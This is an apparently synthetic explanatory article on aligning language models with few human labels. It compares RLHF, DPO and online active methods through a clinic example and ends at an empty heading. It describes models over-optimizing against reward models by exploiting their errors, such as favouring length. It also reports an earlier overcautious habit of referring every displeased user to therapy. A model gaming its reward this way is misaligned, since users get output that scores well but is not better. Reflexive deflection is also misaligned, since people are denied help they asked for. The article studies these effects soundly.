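# Aligning language models with little human feedback: fine-tuning compared with memory-based methods

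## Feedback, reward models and how label cost is counted

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Predicting text is a different goal from answering requests well, so developers add a stage called alignment, which uses people's judgements of the model's output to steer it towards the responses people want. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which changes the model's numerical weights. A smaller body of research covers memory-based methods, which leave the weights unchanged and consult a store of judged outputs while the model writes. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and advocates of memory-based methods claim that these methods need fewer.

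Suppose a clinic wants a language model to draft replies to patients' written questions. The model it starts with, called the base model, writes fluently, but only a doctor can reliably tell a good reply from a poor one, and the clinic can pay its doctors for 1,000 judgements. Each judgement is a label, and 1,000 is the clinic's label budget. A doctor can give a label by scoring one reply or by choosing the better of two replies to the same question, which is called a comparison. *Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) also allowed its memory-based method, ALEC, 1,000 scores, which were meant to represent the limited feedback that an expert or a user could give.

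### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known form of fine-tuning on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which gave the model a reasonable starting point. The procedure then has three more steps.

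The contractors compared the model's responses to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then fitted a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Training raised that number for responses the contractors had preferred and lowered it for the others. The last step used no human labels. The language model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring responses more probable. The contractors later preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

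The reward model makes the procedure affordable because, once it exists, it can score any number of new responses. It also turns choices into the numbers that reinforcement learning requires. Another premise behind it, according to *RLHF DECIPHERED* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), is that a reward model's errors should shrink faster than the language model's as labels accumulate, because judging text is supposedly easier than writing it. The paper presents this as an expectation, not a measured result.

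A reward model fitted to a limited set of labels will score some responses too highly, and a language model trained hard against it will drift towards those responses. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The divergence is zero when both models give every continuation the same probability, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on text that was unlikely under the original.

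Developers can run these steps once or in rounds. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the version in rounds. Developers fit the reward model to the preference data, update the language model, and sample new pairs of responses from the updated model, which people then judge for the next round. Labels gathered this way are called online labels, while offline labels all concern the starting model's outputs. The clinic could collect 1,000 offline labels in a week, but online labelling would need its doctors repeatedly during training.

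### Where the information in a label ends up

RLHF stores the doctors' feedback only as changes to the model's weights, which makes it a parametric method. Training a separate scorer on the labels and using it to steer an unchanged language model is also parametric, because the information from the labels is again stored in trained weights. A non-parametric method keeps the judged examples themselves. When a new question comes in, it finds the stored text most similar to the reply in progress and estimates the reply's score from the recorded scores.

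Do and colleagues argue that the non-parametric design has the advantage when labels are few. They say a small trained scorer often fails to learn how text maps to scores, while a large one overfits, matching its few training examples closely and doing badly on anything else. A memory-based method has no scorer to train, but its estimates depend on having similar stored cases. If a patient asks about something unlike every stored case, the nearest examples may have little bearing on it, while a trained model might have learned a general rule that still applies, such as always mentioning when to seek urgent care. Which kind of method works better depends largely on how often new prompts resemble old ones and how many labels it takes to learn such a rule.

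Researchers call a method "efficient" if it saves labels, computation or machine memory, but a method that saves one may not save the others. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define data efficiency by the number of requests to the source of reward, and computational efficiency by the number of samples drawn from the language model. These counts can differ widely. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study of online RLHF, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) draw sixteen responses to a prompt but request only one comparison between two of them. Foster and colleagues observe that labels are often the tighter constraint because human labelling is expensive and slow.

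*Efficient RLHF* (2023), subtitled "Reducing the Memory Usage of PPO", is about saving computer memory. That might let the clinic rent a smaller computer, but its doctors would have just as much to read. In a memory-based method, "memory" instead means the store of judged examples, which can be tiny. ALEC's store takes up about 9 megabytes for 1,000 samples. The clinic is short of labels, and the comparison between fine-tuning and memory-based methods is about how many labels each one needs.

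### A model in place of the people

To learn how a method behaves with 1,000 labels, a researcher has to run it and competing methods on several models and tasks, then have all the results graded. Using human judges for this soon becomes unaffordable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed many measurements of small effects for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the "gold" reward model, and a model in this role is also called a "true reward model". Whatever it scored higher counted as better by definition. It supplied 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models as they would have with human data. A reward-model call is one request to a true reward model for a score, and Do and colleagues state their budget in these calls.

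Such a scorer also makes mistakes. The three that Do and colleagues used, for harmlessness, helpfulness and summary quality, pick the response that people preferred in 72 to 74% of test cases. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about as often, 73% of the time. The two figures come from different data and the match is partly luck, but some of the scorers' apparent error must be human disagreement that no single score could reproduce.

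A fixed score hides disagreement between people. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that it averages over everyone who gave feedback, and the average may match nobody's preferences. For example, one doctor may want short replies and another thorough ones. A fixed score also ignores variation within one person, who may judge the same reply differently when tired or after a change of mind, because the true reward model always gives the same reply the same score. Asghari and colleagues restore some of this variation. Their simulator, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, converts the difference between two scores into a probability and then draws the choice at random, so either reply can win when the scores are close. All the choices still follow one rule, so the simulator doesn't represent reviewers with different standards. Gao and colleagues also tried random choices, but found the results noisier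 and went back to always marking the higher-scoring reply as the winner.

Noise-free labels are more informative than labels from reviewers who are tired and disagree with each other. If 1,000 calls are enough in an experiment with noise-free labels, that number is probably a lower limit for human reviewers, and the clinic might need considerably more.

The size of the stand-in matters too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that researchers generally choose a true reward model much larger than the ones they train, to mimic human preferences that are too complex for a limited network to capture fully. Asghari and colleagues follow that practice, with a simulator far larger than the 9-billion-weight model it judges. The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers used by Do and colleagues are fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 large, which has fewer than a billion weights,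 and they judge language models with 7 billion. The preferences of such a small scorer may be easier to learn than a doctor's. Every method in that study had the same scorer to learn from, so this concern applies more to the size of the gains than to the ranking of the methods.

Papers usually use the stand-in to grade the finished systems as well, typically by win rate, the share of test prompts on which a method's response beats the comparison model's. A win rate of 50% means no difference. Do and colleagues count a win whenever the method's response gets the higher score, however small the difference, while Asghari and colleagues average the simulator's preference probabilities. If a method's response had a 60% chance of being chosen on every prompt, the first calculation would give 100% and the second 60%, so the two papers' win rates are not directly comparable. Win rates also have sampling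 error, about three percentage points either way for a win rate near 50% on 1,000 prompts.

### Rules for counting

Two scores for responses to the same prompt yield one comparison, so 1,000 scoring calls yield 500 comparisons if each response appears in only one pair. The comparison keeps the order of the two responses but loses the size of the gap. The ratio is different for people because, as Chaudhari and colleagues suggest, giving an exact score may take significantly more mental effort than choosing the better response and is more prone to inconsistency. The difference between scores and comparisons affects whether experiments are fair. Do and colleagues compared ALEC with direct preference optimization (DPO), among other methods. DPO trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For DPO, they sampled two responses to each training prompt and had both scored.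 If they did so for all 1,000 training prompts, DPO received 1,000 comparisons and used 2,000 calls.

The label count also depends on whether one counts rankings or the pairs within them. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The same data set therefore contains 33,000 rankings, or between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The comparison counts overstate how much information the data contains, because the pairs within a ranking largely repeat one another. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and identifying one of those orders takes about 18.5 yes-or-no answers, about half the number of pairs. Because of this repetition, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled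 all the pairs together as if they were independent, so they had to process each prompt's pairs as one unit.

A label collected while building a system also differs from a label needed for every prompt the system later answers, as Best-of-*K* shows. The language model writes *K* responses to a prompt, a scorer rates them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Nothing has to be learned beforehand, but if the scorer is the true reward model, each prompt requires *K* calls to it for as long as the system is in use. Do and colleagues left Best-of-*K* out of their main comparison because even Best-of-2 on their smallest test set, about 1,000 prompts, would take 2,000 calls.

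| Method | Calls beforehand | Calls for 1,000 prompts | Calls for 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 with the true reward model | 0 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Best-of-15 with the true reward model | 0 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| Learning from 1,000 calls in advance | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With its 1,000 labels, the clinic could run Best-of-2 on 500 questions or Best-of-15 on 66. Having doctors score fifteen drafts of each reply would be sensible if the clinic expected only 60 questions in total, but a service that runs for years would soon use up the labels.

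When a learned reward model chooses among the responses, selection needs no new labels beyond those used to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues ran Best-of-*K* this way with up to 60,000 responses per prompt, which took an enormous amount of computation. Best-of-*K* also moves the output away from the base model, even though it changes no weights. Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence as log *K* − (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is about 0.19 for *K* = 2 and 1.77 for *K* = 15. They found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to get comparable improvement, and concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods.

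Researchers also use the true reward model to evaluate the system. A win rate over 1,000 test prompts takes 2,000 scores, one for each of the two responses compared on each prompt. Researchers normally leave these out of the label budget because the scores only measure the system. But if they try several settings and keep the one with the best win rate, they should count the scores for every setting tried, because those scores helped build the system.

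The number of uncounted labels can be large. Asghari and colleagues reserved 1,000 prompts for testing and choosing settings, and another 1,000 for the final evaluation, so that those choices would not inflate the final result. For their offline baseline, they saved the language model at every 160th update and kept the version with the highest win rate on the test prompts. A run on 200,000 comparisons, in batches of 64, has 3,125 updates and therefore produces 19 saved versions, not counting the starting point. Grading each of them on 1,000 prompts takes about 19,000 more verdicts from the simulator, but the paper's label counts include only the comparisons collected for training. A learned reward model can make such choices without new labels, though its errors then affect the choice. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to pick the best instructions to place before GPT-3's prompts. If the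 clinic instead had its doctors judge 200 replies under each of five settings, tuning would use all 1,000 labels.

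## Why preference fine-tuning needs many labels

Suppose one of the clinic's doctors reads two draft replies to a question about a rash and picks the first. In RLHF, that choice helps train a reward model, which is then used in reinforcement learning to train the language model that replies to patients. Some of the doctor's knowledge is lost at each stage, and only more labels can make up for it.

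### How much one comparison tells a reward model

The doctor may have had several reasons for choosing the first reply, but the data set records only which reply won. Developers then need a rule that connects scores to choices. Most use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives replies A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the rule says that a person prefers A with probability

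P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score does not change these probabilities.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for one comparison, which Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, give in its standard form, is

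loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

A model that scores both replies equally has a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing by coin flip. The loss falls to 0.05 if the model scores the chosen reply three points higher, and rises to 3.05 if it scores the rejected reply three points higher.

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable or the judge sometimes errs. Suppose the clinic knows that one of two replies is better by one point, but not which. A doctor who follows the Bradley-Terry rule picks the better one 73% of the time, so one label makes the clinic 73% sure, a gain of about 0.16 bits. The clinic can become 95% sure by asking different doctors until one reply leads by three votes, which takes about six labels on average. At that rate, 1,000 labels are enough to order about 170 pairs of replies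 with this confidence.

Experiments show similar amounts of noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, drew 300,000 labels at random according to this rule, using scores from a 70-billion-weight reward model, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted the order of the scores. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with its paid crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if both groups had chosen at random.

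### From scores to a changed language model

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning changes the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The number β sets the price of moving away from the original model. This problem has an exact solution. Writing π for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for the original's, the best possible model gives a reply *y* to a prompt *x* the probability

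π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β)

When one reply scores two points above another, fine-tuning multiplies its likelihood relative to the other by 7.4 with β = 1 and by 55 with β = 0.5. A small β therefore lets small differences in score change the output a great deal, including differences that exist only because the reward model is wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this solution in 2023. They solved the equation for the reward, which gives *r*(*x*,*y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, as the Bradley-Terry rule requires. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

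DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Training on this loss makes the chosen reply more probable, relative to the original model, than the rejected one. Developers don't have to train a second model or use reinforcement learning. But the language model's own probabilities now serve as the reward, and the model has to learn them from the same verdicts under the same rule, with each verdict providing at most one bit of information.

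Basic DPO trains only on the judged pairs, whereas RLHF can get more from the same labels by using its reward model to score new replies. Asghari and colleagues tried updating their language model directly from choices, without a reward model. The best version they found improved somewhat on ordinary offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online method, which kept the reward model.

### Many weights, few bits

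A thousand comparisons contain at most 1,000 bits of information, the same as 125 characters of plain text, while a reward model may have a billion weights or more. Pretraining has already given most of those weights useful values, so the labels only have to show which features of a reply people care about. Even so, many different features could explain the same labels. If the doctors labeling the replies usually prefer ones that are long and list warning signs, the labels may not show which of the two features they liked. A reward model that learns to favor length will predict the recorded choices well but score a long reply with no warning signs too highly.

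Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts in two sets of human preferences. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, leaving each comparison out of five subsets, to measure how much better the model did on comparisons it had seen in training. The models used much of their capacity to memorize easy comparisons, where people had strongly preferred one response. They also learned to recognize which language model had written a response, and on unseen comparisons they relied too heavily on length and on whether the response complied with the request. The models therefore used some of the information in the labels to learn how the data were collected.

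Gao and colleagues measured how many labels a reward model needs to learn anything useful. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights on varying numbers of labeled comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size had a loss barely better than chance, and using them to train a language model improved it correspondingly little. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the final true score, but training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

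ALEC's 1,000 scoring calls would yield 500 comparisons, a quarter of that threshold, and Gao and colleagues' labels had no noise. But the threshold may not hold for every reward model. Larger models did not cross it much earlier, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be peculiar to their set-up. Newer models are also better pretrained. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found one smooth curve fitted the whole range.

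To get that curve, they had each reward model choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true score it reached for any number of responses. The gain rose roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for one based on log *M* and 80.3% for one based on √*M*. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less certain than the fact that it rises slowly. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger data sets also covered more prompts, and the smallest covered only two. Part of the gain probably came from this greater variety.

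One explanation is that fine-tuning resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 1,000 draws is usually better than the best of 100, but not by much. In a mathematical model of this process, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and each response has a probability *p* of being a suitable answer to any given prompt. In this model, no method can gain more than √(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)) standard deviations of true reward over the base model after *M* comparisons. The table gives this limit for three values of *p*.

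| Comparisons | Every response suits every prompt (*p* = 1) | One in 100 does | One in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 2.47 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 3.26 | 2.47 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 3.90 | 3.26 |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels raises the ceiling by only 27% if every judged response is relevant to every question, but more than doubles it if only one in 1,000 is relevant to a given question. The need for labels therefore depends heavily on how far a judgement about one question applies to others. The ceiling applies to the simplified model, in which labels give no information about responses outside the comparisons. A real reward model can generalize to such responses, with varying success.

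Hou and colleagues used more than 200,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage of training a language model with 9 billion weights. The model's score from the reward model kept rising, but its results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Asghari and colleagues cite this work as showing that much more preference data brings insignificant gains, but the levelling off concerned reinforcement learning prompts, which need no new human labels.

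More data for the reward model itself did help. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on 11,000 mathematics questions, with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each, all labelled right or wrong. They also varied the number of questions while keeping 40 solutions to each. Adding solutions or questions made the reward model better at picking correct answers, but for data sets of the same size, more questions worked better than more solutions to each question. Correctness in mathematics is much less ambiguous than a preference, so the size of the benefit may differ for the clinic's replies. Still, the clinic would probably do better to have its doctors judge two replies to each of 500 questions than twenty replies to each of 50.

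### Optimization seeks out the errors

When a language model drifts towards responses that its reward model overrates, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true score levels off and then falls. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true score is *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*) for Best-of-*K* and *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*) for reinforcement learning, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant *a* describes how fast the true score rises at first, and *b* describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For example, if *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, the gain for Best-of-*K* would peak at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5 and return to zero at *d* = 5. A better reward model that halved *b* would double the peak gain and move it to *d* = 5. In their experiments, more comparisons gave higher true scores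 and less over-optimization, although *a* and *b* did not change with the amount of data in any simple way.

Random error accounts for part of the shortfall. Some of the highest-scoring responses are good, and others scored well by chance. If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, and both follow a normal distribution, only half of any gain in score is real. But this kind of error cannot make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the judged responses, the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model then writes answers far longer than any that people judged.

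At one stage, Anthropic's models recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues traced the problem to how they had collected the human labels. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two responses. The data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of a sophisticated reply to a delicate request, so the model learned that not engaging with such requests was safe. A clinic's model could go wrong in the same way by telling every patient to see a doctor.

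Bai and colleagues also tested for over-optimization without new human judgements. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained language models against the first reward model and scored their outputs with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores exceeded the second's by a growing margin, which suggests that the language model was exploiting errors particular to the first half of the labels. With larger reward models, the scores agreed for longer. Two reward models of the same design may share errors, so the test can miss some over-optimization.

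DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. The formula fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fits about equally well. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

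The KL penalty keeps the model close to the original, which limits how much training can harm it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not raise the true score that a model reached at a given distance from the original. Aouad and colleagues calculate that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log(*pM*), which for *p* = 1 is 6.9 at 1,000 comparisons and 11.5 at 100,000. With few labels, developers therefore have to keep the model closer to the original and accept a smaller improvement.

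### Labels go out of date

Even a large set of labels covers only the responses that people judged. If the clinic's doctors judge the base model's replies in January, their labels mostly distinguish poor replies from mediocre ones. By March the improved model may write few poor replies, and the clinic needs labels that distinguish between good ones. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes new labels on the current model's output as a way to reduce this mismatch.

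Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week for roughly five weeks and had crowdworkers compare the new models' responses. A reward model trained on all the data they had collected predicted 74% of choices correctly for responses from the initial model, 70% for responses that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several, and 67% for responses from the weekly models. Its training data included all three kinds of responses, so outdated labels can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Good responses are also harder to tell apart, so each comparison between them probably carries less information.

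Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh labels were more useful than old ones by training two language models with 52 billion weights on equal amounts of data, with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of selected responses, and 15,000 from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence that the source of the labels matters as well as their number, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updating, because a third of the second data set came from selection alone. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have favoured the later labels.

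Gao and colleagues predict that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add *b* × *d* × log *k* to the true score. Five rounds would add 1.6 × *b* × *d*, and ten would add 2.3 × *b* × *d*. They did not test this prediction. It assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, so each new reward model has to be as good as the first. The clinic could divide its 1,000 labels into five rounds of 200, but then it would have very few labels for each new kind of reply.

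Asghari and colleagues tried a version that starts a new round after every 25,600 comparisons. They report that shorter rounds improve the results more but require training new models more often. Their fully online method avoids retraining from scratch, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

Frequent updating with reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses more alike, and comparisons between nearly identical responses provide little information for training the reward model. Bai and colleagues therefore collected labels on several versions of their model at once. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies exploitation of the reward model and this loss of variety as the two main obstacles to getting more out of additional training prompts.

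### How many labels developers have used

Published data sets contain far more labels than the clinic's budget allows. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings were at the small end. Meta started its Llama 2 models from about 1.5 million comparisons from existing public collections, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and then gathered new human judgements roughly every week. PRISM and COMMUNITY, the two human data sets that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, are more recent. The table also lists machine-made sets.

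| Data | Year | Who judged | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | 2022 | People | 162,000 |
| PRISM | 2024 | People | 57,900 |
| COMMUNITY, English subset | 2025 | People | 137,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | Reward model | 100,000 |
| Asghari and colleagues | 2026 | Reward model | up to 200,000 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 2026 | Reward model | up to 300,000 |

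As with InstructGPT's rankings, counting pairs can overstate the number of separate decisions. COMMUNITY, for example, has about three comparisons for each of its 45,800 conversation turns. Anthropic's total combines 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness with 44,000 for harmlessness, and about four comparisons came from a typical conversation.

These data sets may be larger than necessary, since their sizes reflect what developers and researchers found worth collecting. Most of them also cover a wide range of requests, from recipes to computer code. A clinic that only answers patients' questions handles a narrower range, so its labels should generalize better from one prompt to the next.

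### What pretraining already supplies

The strongest reason to think small data sets can be enough is that the base model already has most of the abilities it needs. Its training data included both good and bad medical explanations, and fine-tuning may only have to make the good kind more common in its responses. Zhou and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without preference labels, and human judges often rated its responses at least as good as those of systems trained on much more feedback.

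Several results from RLHF are consistent with this. Bai and colleagues conjecture that their training concentrated the model on behaviour it already had rather than teaching it new skills. For much of the training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and selecting the best of the original model's responses would produce a similar pattern. Hou and colleagues found that larger models also gain less. With a reward model of 32 billion weights, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a language model with 9 billion weights to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. A stronger model may have less left to gain, though Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model also contribute.

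Anthropic first trained a model, without preference labels, to behave as if it had just read a set of sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models that Bai and colleagues later trained on large numbers of comparisons, so the labels produced an improvement that imitating a helpful assistant had not.

LIMA's 1,000 examples also contained much more information than 1,000 comparisons would. At 200 words each, the examples would give the model 200,000 words of the writing it should produce, while 1,000 comparisons would give it only 1,000 choices between texts it could already write. The clinic could ask its doctors to write example answers instead of comparing answers, but writing one would take a doctor far longer than comparing two.

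## Fine-tuning with fewer labels by choosing what to ask

Developers learn little from many of the labels they collect through the usual RLHF procedure, in which they draw prompts at random, sample two responses to each and have people judge every pair. A label comparing two nearly identical replies costs the clinic as much as any other. The clinic could keep fine-tuning its model but change which pairs the doctors see, and when. Several experiments with this approach report needing 50% to 90% fewer labels, though one careful test found no consistent benefit from selecting the pairs.

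### One prompt, two responses, one choice

Researchers usually describe the problem as a contextual duelling bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines can learn how well each one pays only by spending money on it. In a duelling bandit, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. The problem is contextual if the best machine depends on circumstances that change from round to round.

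Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, explain how alignment fits this description. In each round, the learner receives a prompt (the context) and picks two responses (the action). A person then chooses between them, and the learner can use that choice before the next round. The choice is partly random, with a probability that follows the Bradley-Terry rule. The learner's regret for the round is the score of the best possible response minus the average score of the two it picked. For example, if the best reply to a patient would score 5 and the doctor sees replies that score 4 and 2, the regret is 2.

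How much regret matters depends on who reads the responses. If the clinic collected choices from patients who were relying on the replies, it would want both replies to be good in every round. Liu and colleagues call this setting "explore and exploit". Bad drafts don't harm doctors who are paid to judge them, so only the quality of the finished model counts, and the clinic can show the doctors odd replies whenever their choices would be informative. Bandit theorists call this setting best-arm identification.

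Liu and colleagues say that a method that saves labels should use online labels and be active, meaning that it selects responses based on how informative a choice between them would be. Offline RLHF has neither property, while a method that shows judges two random samples from the latest model is online but passive. A saving measured against offline RLHF can therefore come from either property or both.

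### Choosing the pair on which reward estimates differ most

Asghari and colleagues obtained their tenfold saving with a method that has both properties. They processed their prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, the current language model wrote sixteen responses, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) from the five it rated most probable so that the responses varied. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and the simulated human judged one of these pairs.

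An ordinary reward model is little help in picking that pair, because it gives each response a single score without estimating how wrong that score might be. Asghari and colleagues therefore attached 100 small extra scorers to theirs. Each scorer adds the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the choices. Where the data contain many relevant choices, the second network learns to compensate for the first, and the 100 scores come close together. Elsewhere, the random networks still have a large effect and the scores differ. The scorers increased the reward model's size by well under 5%.

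For every pair, each of the 100 scorers gave a probability that the first response would win. The simulator judged the pair whose probabilities had the greatest variance.

An example with four scorers shows which pairs this rule selects. A patient asks about a rash. Reply A recommends a cream, and a visit to the doctor if the rash spreads. Reply B gives the same advice in different words. Reply C tells the patient to see a doctor today, and reply D discusses a different condition. All four scorers give A and B a 2 and D a −2, but their scores for C are 0, 1, 3 and 4.

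| Pair | Probability that the first reply wins, by scorer | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| A and C | 88%, 73%, 27%, 12% | 0.099 |
| A and D | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0 |
| C and D | 88%, 95%, 99%, 99.8% | 0.002 |

The clinic would ask its doctor to choose between A and C or, equally usefully, between B and C. All four scorers predict 50% for A against B, so the doctor's choice between those two cannot show which scorer is right. The scorers disagree about A against C, and if they are equally likely to be right, the doctor's choice gives about 0.32 bits of information about which one is. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so it cannot distinguish the useful question from the useless one.

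One example prompt from Asghari and colleagues asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative in sentiment. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral".

After the simulator judged the 64 pairs, the researchers updated the reward model, the extra scorers and then the language model before starting the next batch. The language model learned from the judged pairs and from pairs that the reward model picked, such as the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. It then trained on pairs that the reward model picked for 64 more prompts, without any new labels, so each batch of 64 labels guided training on 128 prompts.

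Each update makes a response more or less probable according to *p* − ½, where *p* is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response would win. In a pair where one response has *p* = 0.8, that response gets a push of +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. Earlier online methods improved for some batches and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every push. A constant of 0.02 would change the pushes above to +0.32 and −0.28. The constant probably helps because making a rejected response less probable makes all other text more probable, including text that nobody would want. Keeping an earlier version of the model or training more slowly also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

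They also changed the KL penalty to penalize distance from a running average of the model's recent weights rather than from the original model. This keeps each step small but lets the model move a long way from where it started.

### The tenfold gain and the thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues drew on 200,000 different training prompts. They ran their online method with randomly chosen pairs as well, and credit both online learning and the selection of pairs with large gains. The tenfold reduction, from 200,000 labels to fewer than 20,000, combines both gains.

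The same simulator graded the results, so a method that quickly learned the simulator's quirks would also score higher. Other researchers cannot easily check the result, because the paper says it does not aim to give enough detail to reproduce it.

The paper's most striking figure is a projection. With 1 million labels, Asghari and colleagues expect their method to match offline RLHF trained on 1 billion, a gain of 1,000 times. They fitted a curve to each method's measured win rates and extended it:

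w(*n*) = 1 − 0.5 × (*n*/*a*)^(−*b*)

Here *w* is the win rate after *n* labels, *a* is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and *b* sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. If *b* were 0.1, ten times as many labels would remove about a fifth of the losses. The paper does not give the fitted values. Extending the offline curve from 200,000 labels to 1 billion is a 5,000-fold extrapolation, so a small error in *b* greatly changes the projected gain.

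The clinic would have far fewer labels, about 1,000. For curves of this form, the number of offline labels needed to match the online method grows as a fixed power of the number of online labels. In the paper, 20,000 online labels match 200,000 offline labels, and 1 million match 1 billion, which makes that power about 2.2. If the same relation holds for smaller numbers, the online method's advantage disappears at about 2,800 labels, and offline RLHF does better below that. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and the formula must fail close to zero labels, where it gives win rates below 50%. Still, the tenfold gain at 20,000 labels is no guide to the gain at 1,000. With batches of 64, the clinic's labels would allow only fifteen full rounds of updates, and the extra scorers would probably still differ mainly because of their random starting weights.

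### Conflicting rules for choosing a question

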